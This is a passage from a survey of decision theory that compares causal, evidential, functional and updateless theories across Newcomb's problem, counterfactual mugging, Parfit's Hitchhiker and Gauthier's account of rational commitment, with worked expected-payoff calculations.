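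The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. The agent's act is evidence about the box only until she learns about the connection, so Ahmed thinks she faces two different problems and may rationally choose differently in each. Neal's argument will therefore not persuade someone who cares only about evidence. An FDT agent has less reason to resist it, because she also ignores merely statistical links.

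Neal thinks FDT would lose a major argument if it made the same recommendation as CDT here. If poor results count against CDT, they count equally against FDT when the predictor uses categories. FDT could instead recommend taking one box on the grounds that the forecast depends on the choices of earlier participants, whose decision functions might also have returned something different. Neal considers this extravagant. Demski's fairy tale example shows how it could work, but only to the extent that the earlier participants reasoned as the agent does.

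### An agent who may be the simulation

Neal argues that to be right 99.99% of the time, the predictor would have to simulate a participant's thoughts and surroundings in detail, because categories would not be enough. Her choice might depend on whether she recalls a particular memory, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulation is conscious, so a participant who knows the predictor's method can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation.

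This changes CDT's calculation. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Assuming that the two are equally likely and that she wants the real participant to have the money either way, the advantage of taking one box is:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, and the agent only has to consider what her choice would cause. The chances don't need to be equal, since with these payoffs taking one box is better whenever her probability of being the simulation is above about 0.001.

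The argument depends on the agent caring about the real participant. If she would not care about the real participant's winnings after learning that she was the simulation, she should choose as if she were real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care, because the simulation has almost the same thoughts as the real participant and never knows she is a simulation. The argument also requires a very accurate simulation of a person. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether an imperfect one would be good enough.

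A program running on an ordinary computer would be easy to duplicate. Neal sets this case aside because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one. If they were one, the agent could not ask which of the two she was.

When the predictor simulates a conscious agent, Neal calls FDT "superfluous", since CDT already recommends one box. He leaves open whether a forecast could follow the agent's reasoning too closely to count as statistics without involving a conscious simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests that a predictor might forecast accurately without simulating anyone, but adds that a defender of the simulation argument could reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent is itself conscious. That reply is less plausible when the agent is a simple program. A predictor might prove the program's output from its source code,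 and neither the program nor the proof need be conscious. CDT would then recommend both boxes, while FDT would recommend one because the forecast depends on the program's function.

Neal's argument also relies on a fact about computation. Functionalists hold that whether the simulation has a mind depends on how it works, and many would say specifically on which computation it carries out. If MacAskill is right that the computation depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, then whether the agent might be the simulation depends on that choice too.

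The argument does not extend to the Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, where both prisoners are real and each receives her own payoff. Even if a prisoner can't tell which of the two she is, CDT recommends defecting unless she cares about the other's payoff. FDT's recommendation to cooperate therefore still depends on a non-causal link.

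## Choosing a policy before taking the evidence into account

An FDT agent who sees the million in transparent Newcomb leaves the extra $1,000 behind. She lets the forecast vary with the output of her decision function, and she ignores what she sees when she compares her options. Some theories have the second feature without the first. A theory is updateless if it ranks policies by the agent's probabilities from before she made her observation. She then does what the best policy prescribes for the observation she actually made, so her evidence affects what she does but not which policy counts as best.

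In cohesive decision theory, Dai's updateless decision theory and policy-CDT, the agent chooses a policy before taking the evidence into account. The theories differ in what the agent supposes to be different and in whose earlier probabilities she uses.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Some agents do badly only because they cannot commit themselves in advance. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. The whole apple gives her 1 unit of utility, and each piece gives her a share proportional to its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Accepting any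 one piece doesn't affect whether she accepts infinitely many, so both CDT and EDT tell her to accept each one, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she could take the first hundred pieces, stop, and have almost the whole apple.

Arntzenius and his co-authors blame Eve's inability to bind herself and not the theory she follows. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. Doing well in that problem does not excuse a theory for doing badly in this one. He also points out that a theory can avoid the disaster without any binding, by telling the agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do. This is cohesive decision theory. The agent considers comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and ranks them as follows:

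CoEU(*CS*) = Σ ic(*w* : *CS*) · iu(*w*)

Here *CS* is the strategy, *w* is a possible world, and *ic* and *iu* are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon marks a supposition, which one can interpret using conditional probability for an evidential version or causal supposition for a causal version. A "decision problem" includes the agent's current credences, so a good strategy can prescribe different acts as she learns more.

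It is hard to say which of an agent's credences count as initial. Meacham considers it arbitrary to use the first credences she ever had. He prefers her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also gives a second formula for an agent who can rely only on her present attitudes. She uses her current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been.

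Arntzenius's betting case shows that choosing a policy before taking the evidence into account can help an evidential agent even when no predictor rewards her policy. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. EDT favours the Red Sox whatever he tells her, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore always backs the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the series. The evidential version of cohesive decision theory instead recommends the policy that is best by her probabilities before the predictor speaks. By those probabilities, backing the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, so she backs them every time and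 expects to win $7.

The theory also has some odd results. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes in. Her best strategy is to go in and not drink, so according to the theory she should go in, even though she will probably drink once she is there.

### A program that does not update

Wei Dai arrived at a similar idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) by asking how to design an artificial agent. He imagines a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. S works out what would follow if it returned Y on X instead of Z. It treats the physical world as a larger program that runs S in various places. If S's output on X were different, it would be different everywhere the world runs S on X. The results of programs logically tied to S would also change, such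 as one that always returns the first digit of S's output. Dai's supposition therefore covers as much as FDT's, whereas Meacham's strategies belong to a single agent.

The probabilities in Dai's theory come from the designers of the program S, who give it a fixed set of possible worlds and a measure of how much each one matters. S never rules out a world after an observation. It can ignore worlds that never give it the input X, but only because its output on X makes no difference there.

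In ordinary problems, S still acts as if it had updated. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, S must state the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best policy is to answer 5/10 for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second. Bayesian updating would give the same answers, but S finds them by looking for the policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn.

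Dai's original theory chose an output for one input at a time, so it had the difficulty with the two copies who must write different letters. His revised theory chooses a whole mapping *f* from inputs to outputs. McAllister writes its expected utility as:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*)

*E* is a complete history of the worlds S cares about, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability S assigns to that history if it implements *f*. The current input does not appear in the formula, so S can find the best mapping once and never calculate an expected utility again. M has to estimate what follows logically from an output, and Dai leaves open how a program could do this.

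### Adding the policy to the graph

A causal graph can show how updating and causation each contribute to a theory's advice. In the mechanised causal graphs that MacDermott and colleagues use, each ordinary variable has a second node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule, which is her whole policy if she has only one decision to make. The mechanism of a forecast is the predictor's method of forecasting.

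In the graph of transparent Newcomb, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to her act. Another runs from her policy to the mechanism of the forecast, because the predictor responds to her policy. The forecast determines what is in the box, and she sees the contents before she chooses, so an arrow also runs from the forecast to her act. Her payoff depends on the forecast and the act.

If *D* is the act and Obs is what the agent has observed, a CDT agent ranks acts by:

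E[U | do(*D* = *d*), Obs]

An updateless agent who reasons causally ranks policies by:

E[U | do(rule = *f*)]

Setting the policy changes both the act and the forecast, whereas setting the act leaves the forecast unchanged. Policy-CDT, which MacDermott and colleagues also call updateless CDT, applies the second formula to an ordinary causal graph. The agent supposes that she had a different policy and uses the probabilities she had before she looked into the box.

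With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these expected payoffs:

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Takes one box | Takes one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
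| Takes both | Takes one box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

An agent who follows CDT or EDT takes both boxes whatever she sees, so she can expect about $11,000. She would bind herself beforehand to leave the $1,000 whenever the million is there, if she could, because this would raise her expected payoff to $990,010. Policy-CDT recommends that she leave the $1,000 in that case even if she hasn't bound herself.

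A causal decision theorist can accept that these figures show which policy is best to have and still call the resulting act irrational. Schwarz agrees that almost everyone who leaves the $1,000 gets a million, but he holds that an agent who sees the million should take both boxes.

### Why changing the policy is not enough

If the agent compares policies but still conditions on seeing the million, she ranks them by E[U | do(rule = *f*), million]. The million is there under every policy she considers, so the policies differ only in how many boxes she takes on seeing it. Leaving the $1,000 gives her $1,000,000 and taking it gives her $1,001,000, which is the same comparison a CDT agent makes. Her policy can affect her payoff through the forecast as well as through her act, but conditioning on the million fixes the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues say it is difficult even to construct a reasonable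 problem in which selecting a policy rather than an act changes the recommendation for an agent who conditions on her observation.

Ignoring the observation while still choosing an act does not help a causal agent either. She would go back to giving the million the same probability *p* under both acts, and taking both boxes would again be worth $1,000 more. To act as she would have committed to acting, she has to ignore the observation and also choose a policy instead of an act.

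A causal agent who chooses a plan after the forecast can even do worse than one who makes each choice separately. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adapts a case of Ahmed's in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if and only if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. She can also let a coin decide, and the predictor foresees that she will do so but not how the coin will land. Then, without looking in the box, she bets on whether the predictor was right about the number of boxes she took. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

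If she makes the two choices separately, she can settle on one box, since the other is empty and adds nothing. She is then sure that the predictor was right, bets accordingly and ends up with $125. If she must choose a plan for both stages at once, she cannot settle on taking one box and betting that he was right. If she expected to follow that plan, she would be sure that the $100 was there, and taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong would be worth $175. The only plan that still looks best once she expects to follow it is to toss the coin and bet that he was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. If her plan were in place before the forecast, the forecast would vary with the plan, and the best plan under policy-CDT would be to take one box and bet that he was right, which is worth $125.

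### Six theories from two choices

MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by two features. A theory may condition on the option (evidential), intervene on it in an ordinary causal graph (causal) or intervene on it in a logical-causal graph (functional). It may also be updateful, which means that it evaluates acts given the observation, or updateless, which means that it evaluates policies without conditioning on the observation. This makes six theories, which give the following advice:

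| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (updateful) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT (updateful) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT (policy-CDT) | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT (updateless) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

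Policy-CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem because the agent's policy causally influences the forecast. Her policy has no causal influence on her copy's policy, which only shares its source code with hers, so she defects as an ordinary CDT agent does. Updatelessness makes no difference here because she has nothing to observe before she chooses. Updateful FDT takes both boxes when the agent can see the million, but it cooperates with the copy. An agent can therefore choose a policy without accepting logical dependence, and vice versa. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* draws the same distinction. It treats updatelessness as a question about keeping commitments, and leaves the choice of counterfactual to the dispute between EDT and CDT.

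Policy-CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem also depends on timing. Meacham considers a predictor who makes his forecast before the agent is born. Even if she can bind herself, she can't influence the forecast, so if she reasons causally she takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. In a causal graph of this case, something earlier, such as her genes, would have to explain why her policy and the forecast match, as the shared source code does for the copies. The table therefore assumes that her policy is in place before the predictor makes his forecast.

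A randomised trial that assigned people policies instead of acts could estimate the quantities for policy-CDT. If the assignment came before the forecast, people assigned a one-boxing policy would mostly find the million. There is still no comparable experiment for FDT.

Updateless EDT needs only observational data, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. In XOR Blackmail, updateless EDT refuses to pay, as FDT does, because a policy of paying is no evidence about termites before any letter arrives. The two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers regard as poorly defined, such as the Smoking Lesion. The observational data would still be difficult to collect, because an observer would have to know people's whole policies, including how they would have responded to things they never saw.

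### Forecasts of a response

A transparent version of Newcomb's problem can contradict itself. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if he forecasts that the agent will take one box, and her policy is to take one box only when the million is missing. If he forecasts that she will take one box, he fills the box, and she sees the million and takes both. If he forecasts that she will take both, he leaves the box empty, and she takes one. Either forecast is wrong, although he is supposed to be highly accurate.

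Meacham excludes agents whose dispositions would make a correct forecast impossible. An agent who takes one box if and only if the million is there poses the opposite problem, because either forecast would be correct. Meacham stipulates that the predictor leaves the box empty in that case.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction by using the rule behind the payoff table, on which the predictor forecasts only how the agent would respond to seeing the million. That response is part of her policy, so it is the same whatever the predictor puts in the box. In the graph, arrows run from her policy to the forecast and from the forecast to her act. If the forecast also depended on the act, there would be a loop. They stress that the difficulty also arises outside causal reasoning, since even the statement that the forecast matches the act in 99% of cases is false for some policies.

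Under this rule, the agent may have any of the four policies in the table. If she has the last one, she takes both boxes when she sees the million and only one box when she sees that the million is missing. The predictor usually leaves the million out, so she takes only the empty box and gets nothing. His forecast was still correct, because it was about what she would have done if she had seen the million. A drawback of this rule is that when the box is empty, no record of her acts can confirm such a forecast.

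### Counterfactual mugging

Agents who leave the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb are usually millionaires, but in counterfactual mugging the updateless choice costs the agent money and brings her nothing in the situation she is actually in. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines an honest predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. She first hears of the game when he tells her that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money. They will never meet again.

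Both CDT and EDT tell her to refuse, because paying loses $100 and gains nothing. An updateless agent compares the two policies from before the toss:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

She pays, and the predictor does not have to be perfect for this to be worthwhile. If a policy of paying raises the chance of the reward on heads by *d*, it gains 0.5 × *d* × $10,000 and costs 0.5 × $100, so it is worthwhile if *d* is above 0.01. Policy-CDT also recommends paying, as long as her policy was in place before the prediction, because the policy then helps cause the reward.

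Before the toss, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, but after it both recommend refusing. This reversal is the main argument against them here. One reply is that the agent knows more after the toss, so she should do what seems reasonable by her current credences. Meacham answers a similar complaint about cohesive decision theory. He argues that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the complaint assumes the standard theory that is in dispute. If it means doing what the cohesive theory prescribes, an agent who pays is reasonable. His answer removes the charge of inconsistency, but it gives someone who cares only about the actual outcome no reason to hand over $100.

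In a symmetrical version of the game, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and one who always refuses gets nothing. This is a stronger case for being updateless, because the agent who always pays does better however the coin lands. It does not settle the original case, where an agent who pays on tails loses $100 and gets nothing back.

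For the physical coin, the agent has to use a prior from before she learned how it landed. Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so it lands tails in nearly every branch even if quantum physics splits the world into many. The probability of 0.5 therefore measures her earlier ignorance, not how often a version of her gets the reward.

It matters how much of her evidence she sets aside. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invents a contrary predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Nesov's. Suppose an agent who has met neither gives probability *p* to meeting the contrary one and 1 − *p* to meeting Nesov's:

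Pay on tails: (1 − *p*) × $4,950

Refuse on tails: *p* × $10,000

Paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. An agent who ignores the contrary predictor because she has met Nesov's has updated on that meeting. If she may do that, she needs a reason not to update on the coin as well. Her prior could make the contrary predictor unlikely, but the theory doesn't guarantee this. Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, finds it extremely unclear which epistemic position an agent should evaluate policies from, and what policy that position would imply. Meacham's ur-priors are one answer, but she would then have to weigh, without using any evidence, every kind of predictor that might exist.

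### A coin fixed by mathematics

The choice of prior becomes harder in another version by Nesov, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), which replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8. Because it is even, the predictor asks for $100. Had it been odd, he would have given the agent $10,000 if she would have paid in the even case. Let *q* be the probability of an odd digit in the prior she uses. A policy of paying is worth:

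*q* × $10,000 − (1 − *q*) × $100

This is positive if *q* is above about 0.0099. An agent who has not worked out the digit might put *q* at 0.5 and value the policy at $4,950, as before. But the digit is even in every possible world, so if her prior is an ordinary probability function over possible worlds, *q* is 0 and paying is worth −$100, even before she has learned anything. To pay, she needs a logical prior, which gives some probability to mathematical falsehoods, and she must keep using it after calculating the digit.

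If the predictor draws a number *n* at random and looks up the *n*th digit, the agent can consider a different outcome without supposing any false mathematics. The agent needs only an ordinary prior under which the predictor might have drawn another number, and about half of the possible numbers give an even digit.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) presents the problem as one for a designer. Someone who gives even odds that the millionth digit of pi is even will want her program to pay when it is, because she expects to gain from that policy. The program may later see a proof that the digit is even, and from its position, this looks like having to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. A commenter points out that the difficulty of working out the fact matters. Nobody would agree to pay in exchange for a reward that comes only if 1 does not equal 1, since anyone could see in advance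 that the reward would never come. The logical prior must therefore reflect what someone had not yet worked out at a particular time, and a designer who was better at arithmetic would build a program that more often refused to pay.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes one attempt to construct such a prior. The attempt uses theories in which every mathematical statement is either true or false, but which may be inconsistent. The "quality" of a theory is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement, so a fully consistent theory has a quality of 1. A statement gets the quality of the best theory that includes it. A false statement about a distant digit could then get a high quality if the theory containing it broke few requirements.

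Even with a logical prior, a description of the problem must specify what the predictor is predicting. If the digit is odd, he must work out what the agent would have done had it been even. This is a counterpossible, because an odd digit could not have been even, so the difficulty that FDT agents have in supposing a different output now also affects the description of the problem. The difficulty is greater if the agent checks the digit before paying, because the predictor must then suppose that she checks an odd digit correctly and finds it even.

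Nesov suggests that the predictor edit the agent's program by finding the step that calculates whether the digit is even, replacing its result with the opposite answer and running the rest. This is straightforward if the program has one such step. A commenter objects that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if the digit were different, so the result depends on how the predictor makes the edit. There is an objective answer to what the program would do if it were told that the digit was even, since one can run it on that input, but a program that then checked the digit for itself could find out that this was untrue. Another suggestion in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* is to compare proofs. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", the predictor counts the agent as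 someone who would pay. Both may be provable when the digit is odd, since anything follows from a falsehood. The objection to this rule is that it could penalise an agent merely because the digit was easy to calculate.

The editing method may give the agent a causal reason to pay, much as Neal's conscious simulation gave her a causal reason to take one box. If her calculation tells her that the digit is even, she may be the real agent, or she may be an edited program that the predictor is running because the digit is odd. In the second case, paying causes the real agent to get $10,000. If she cares about the real agent's winnings and gives probability *s* to being the edited program, paying is better when *s* × $10,000 is more than (1 − *s*) × $100, that is, when *s* is above about 0.0099. She does not need a logical prior, because she is uncertain about the digit even after her calculation.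 *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies generalisations of this reasoning. This reasoning does not help an agent who knows that the predictor works out her response without running her program. To justify paying, she has to rely on a prior in which the digit might still have been odd.

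## Judging dispositions and acts separately in global causal decision theory

In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying looks best before the toss, but according to CDT the payment itself is a mistake. Updateless theories resolve this conflict in favour of the policy. Near the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill instead proposes judging the disposition and the act separately, a view he calls global causal decision theory (global CDT).

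### What a theory evaluates

MacAskill borrows his terms from moral philosophy and refers readers to Toby Ord's doctoral thesis for more on them. An evaluative focal point is a kind of thing that a theory evaluates, such as an act, a motive, a disposition or a set of rules. Act utilitarianism evaluates only acts, whereas global utilitarianism evaluates everything, judging each thing by its own consequences.

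A theory is direct about a focal point if it judges things of that kind by their own consequences, and indirect if it judges them by their relation to something else. Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism is direct about sets of rules, which it judges by their consequences, and indirect about acts, which it judges by whether they conform to the best set. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has the best consequences, but breaking one promise would do slightly more good. A rule consequentialist thinks it right to keep that promise, while a global consequentialist agrees about the rule but thinks it right to break the promise.

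MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will usually lose. She does better by following advice such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, an act utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and still advise people to follow simple rules like "almost never lie". Someone could meet the utilitarian criterion all her life without having heard of it. MacAskill says he doesn't use CDT, EDT or FDT as a decision procedure himself, since no human brain could do the calculations at every moment.

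### The counterfactual for a disposition

According to global expected utility theory, as MacAskill defines it, the right thing of any kind is whichever one maximises expected utility. Global CDT is the version that calculates expected utility causally. For acts, it gives the same results as ordinary CDT. For a disposition *d* that the agent has from time *t*, the formula becomes:

EU(*d* from *t*) = Σ P(she has *d* from *t* □→ *o*) · U(*o*)

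On Lewis's standard resolution, we hold history fixed until *t*, suppose that the agent then has the disposition, and let events run forward. Anything the disposition causes can vary, including other people's beliefs about her, their offers to her, and her own acts. Her later acts count for or against the disposition along with its other effects. When she evaluates one of those acts, she holds fixed everything that happened before it, including any benefit the disposition has already brought her.

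MacAskill's definition does not include a time, but the calculation requires one. "If she had a different disposition" does not specify how long she would have had it, so a forecast may come before or after the change.

His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is the right act, assuming that the other player would use the money poorly. But a disposition to cooperate is the right one for a player who will face such dilemmas repeatedly, who will get more chances to cooperate by cooperating, or whose disposition other people can detect. In each case, the disposition causes the benefits.

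MacAskill believes that global CDT can provide everything people want from FDT, but exact copies are an exception. If someone copied the agent yesterday and put the copy in another room, a disposition she acquires today has no effect on the copy. Global CDT then recommends both defecting and being disposed to defect, whereas FDT still recommends cooperating.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

A problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how the verdicts on a disposition and an act can differ. An agent's car has broken down in the desert, and she will die unless a passing driver takes her to town. She has no money with her but could pay him once they arrive. He is selfish and will take her only if he expects her to pay. He is good at reading faces, and she is a poor liar. Nobody can force her to pay, and the two will never meet again. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* sets the payment at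 $1,000 and the value of her life to her at $1,000,000.

Suppose that the driver is right 99% of the time, whichever disposition she has. If she has it before he looks at her face, the expected payoffs are:

Disposed to pay: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010

Disposed not to pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Once she is in town, she is safe whatever she does. Paying leaves her with $999,000 and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000, so she should refuse under CDT. She should also refuse under EDT, because she already knows that the driver rescued her. She should pay under FDT, and also under policy-CDT if her policy was in place before the forecast.

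The driver doesn't have to be very accurate. If he is right with probability *q*, the disposition to pay is better when *q* × $999,000 is more than (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000, which is true when *q* is above about 0.50025. Arbital likewise notes that the problem is worth taking seriously even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

The verdict on the disposition depends on when it begins. Suppose the driver has decided whether to take the agent but has not yet told her, and let *p* be her probability that he will take her.

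| When the disposition begins | Disposed to pay | Disposed not to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| After the forecast, before she knows the result | *p* × $999,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 |
| During the drive or on arrival | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

The disposition to pay is better only in the top row. After the forecast, it can no longer help her get a ride and can only cost her $1,000. These verdicts are consistent because "disposed to pay from before the forecast" and "disposed to pay from the moment she gets into the car" are different suppositions with different effects.

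A temporary disposition might be better than any in the table. If the driver can detect only her current disposition, she would do best to be disposed to pay until he has decided and then lose that disposition. That is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If he can also foresee the change, this advantage disappears.

The hitchhiker does not acquire the disposition to pay just because global CDT evaluates it favourably. If she is an ordinary CDT agent who cannot change herself, the driver will probably leave her behind.

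### The disposition a CDT agent would choose

Some agents, such as a program that can rewrite its own code, may be able to change themselves. "Son-of-CDT" is the usual name for the disposition a CDT agent would give itself if it could choose any.

Suppose such a program rewrites itself on Monday and will face two separate Newcomb problems on Wednesday. One predictor examined its code on Sunday, and the other will examine it on Tuesday. Each is right 99% of the time. What the program does on Monday affects Tuesday's forecast, so a disposition to take one box from that predictor is worth $990,000, and a disposition to take both is worth $11,000. Monday's rewrite can't affect Sunday's forecast, so whatever probability the program assigns to the million being there, a disposition to take both boxes from Sunday's predictor is worth $1,000 more than a disposition to take one. Son-of-CDT therefore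 takes one box in Tuesday's problem and both in Sunday's. Sunday's predictor probably foresaw this, in which case the program will get only $1,000 from him.

Son-of-CDT defects against a copy made before Monday. It cooperates with a later copy if neither program can tell which is the original, because Monday's change shapes both. If they could tell, the program would do even better by arranging for the original to defect and the copy to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein's researcher with the virus works from the agent's original source code, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. It will pay him under CDT and under any procedure that CDT would lead it to adopt.

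The new disposition must also stop the program from consulting CDT later. On Wednesday, CDT would favour taking both boxes from Tuesday's predictor as well, because his forecast is by then in the past. A program that still consulted CDT then would take both, and the predictor would have expected it to.

A decision procedure is self-endorsing if an agent who follows it would not choose to replace it. CDT is not self-endorsing when the agent expects others to forecast its behaviour, and critics count this against the theory. They also find son-of-CDT, the procedure a CDT agent would choose as a replacement, unattractive because it treats equally reliable predictors differently depending on whether they examined the agent before or after the switch. A causal decision theorist can reply that the timing matters because the switch can affect only later predictions.

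She can also reply that CDT is a criterion of rational action, and that a criterion may recommend following some other procedure. Many moral philosophers accept this about utilitarianism. MacAskill observes that people who learn that utilitarianism is true may do less good, for instance because they start to seem to be using others. But the comparison does not extend to cases where people abandon a procedure because they calculate badly, since a CDT agent would replace its procedure even if it never made a mistake.

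### Letting the disposition justify the act

David Gauthier argued for much of his career that what makes a disposition or a way of deliberating rational also makes the resulting acts rational. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he adapts a story from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Both would gain from harvesting together, but he will help her only if he expects her to help him in return. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, she doesn't care about him, and she can't deceive him. Once he has helped her, she would only lose by helping him. If she always does what will be best for her from then on, he will foresee that she won't help him, and each will harvest alone. This has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, with labour in place of the $1,000.

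Gauthier concludes that she has misunderstood her reasons. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it best serves the agent's aim, counting both the acts it makes possible and those it leads to. Only someone who will keep her word can give a sincere assurance, so a procedure that favours keeping it is rational. An act is rational if a rational procedure supports it, so she should help her neighbour. Like rule consequentialism and cohesive decision theory, his theory judges acts indirectly.

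In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and the money does not depend on whether you drink. Kavka thinks it could not be rational to drink the toxin, since by morning you have nothing to gain. Gauthier accepts that you should drink it. He points out that you would gladly spend the night tied to a couch, with a device set to pour the toxin into your mouth, if that would convince the scholar. Simply deciding to drink it would get you the same million without the unpleasant night.

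Gauthier thinks an agent should carry out a commitment if and only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. The hitchhiker's commitment passes this test, because an agent who pays ends up with $999,000, and without a sincere assurance she would probably have died. Failed threats usually do not pass. Suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless her neighbour does his part, and he ignores her. If she carries out the threat, she loses the lane. If she had never made it, she would be maintaining the lane alone, which she prefers. Gauthier had previously defended carrying out failed threats, including the threat of nuclear retaliation, but here he withdraws that defence.

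The test also rules out some useful assurances. In another version of the harvest, exchanging help has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 0.2 chance of being worth nothing, and harvesting alone is worth 5. An assurance that she will return her neighbour's help whatever happens has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so it is worth giving. But if she is unlucky, keeping it leaves her with 0 instead of 5, so under the test she should break it. Her neighbour can foresee this, so helping her is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him. Harvesting alone is worth 9, so he does not help. To solve this problem, Gauthier applies the test to general policies. An assurance that turns out badly may belong to a policy that has left her better off than having no policy. This change also makes some threats rational again, such as those of a firm whose policy is to retaliate whenever competitors cut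 their prices.

### Which time counts

The reversal in the hitchhiker's table creates a problem for any theory that lets the best disposition justify the act, because such a theory has to specify when the disposition must be best. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, discusses Mark Vorobej's version of this objection to Gauthier's earlier defence of deterrence. Before a nuclear attack, the best disposition is to retaliate, because it deters the enemy, but after an attack the best disposition is not to retaliate, because retaliation would only cause pointless harm. If acts inherit their rationality from the disposition that is best when the agent acts, retaliation is irrational. And if nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, the agent could not rationally have intended to retaliate.

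Gauthier could reply that a rational agent chooses a disposition once and then stands by it. MacIntosh answers that the same difficulty arises for the disposition to stand by one's dispositions. Before the attack, it is best to have this disposition, but afterwards it is best to be someone who reconsiders.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, examines three principles that Gauthier might hold:

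- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition that one acquired in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better.
- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.

According to (A) and (B), a hitchhiker who made herself trustworthy in the desert should pay, because that disposition saved her life. According to (C), she should not pay, because once she reaches town, paying can only cost her money.

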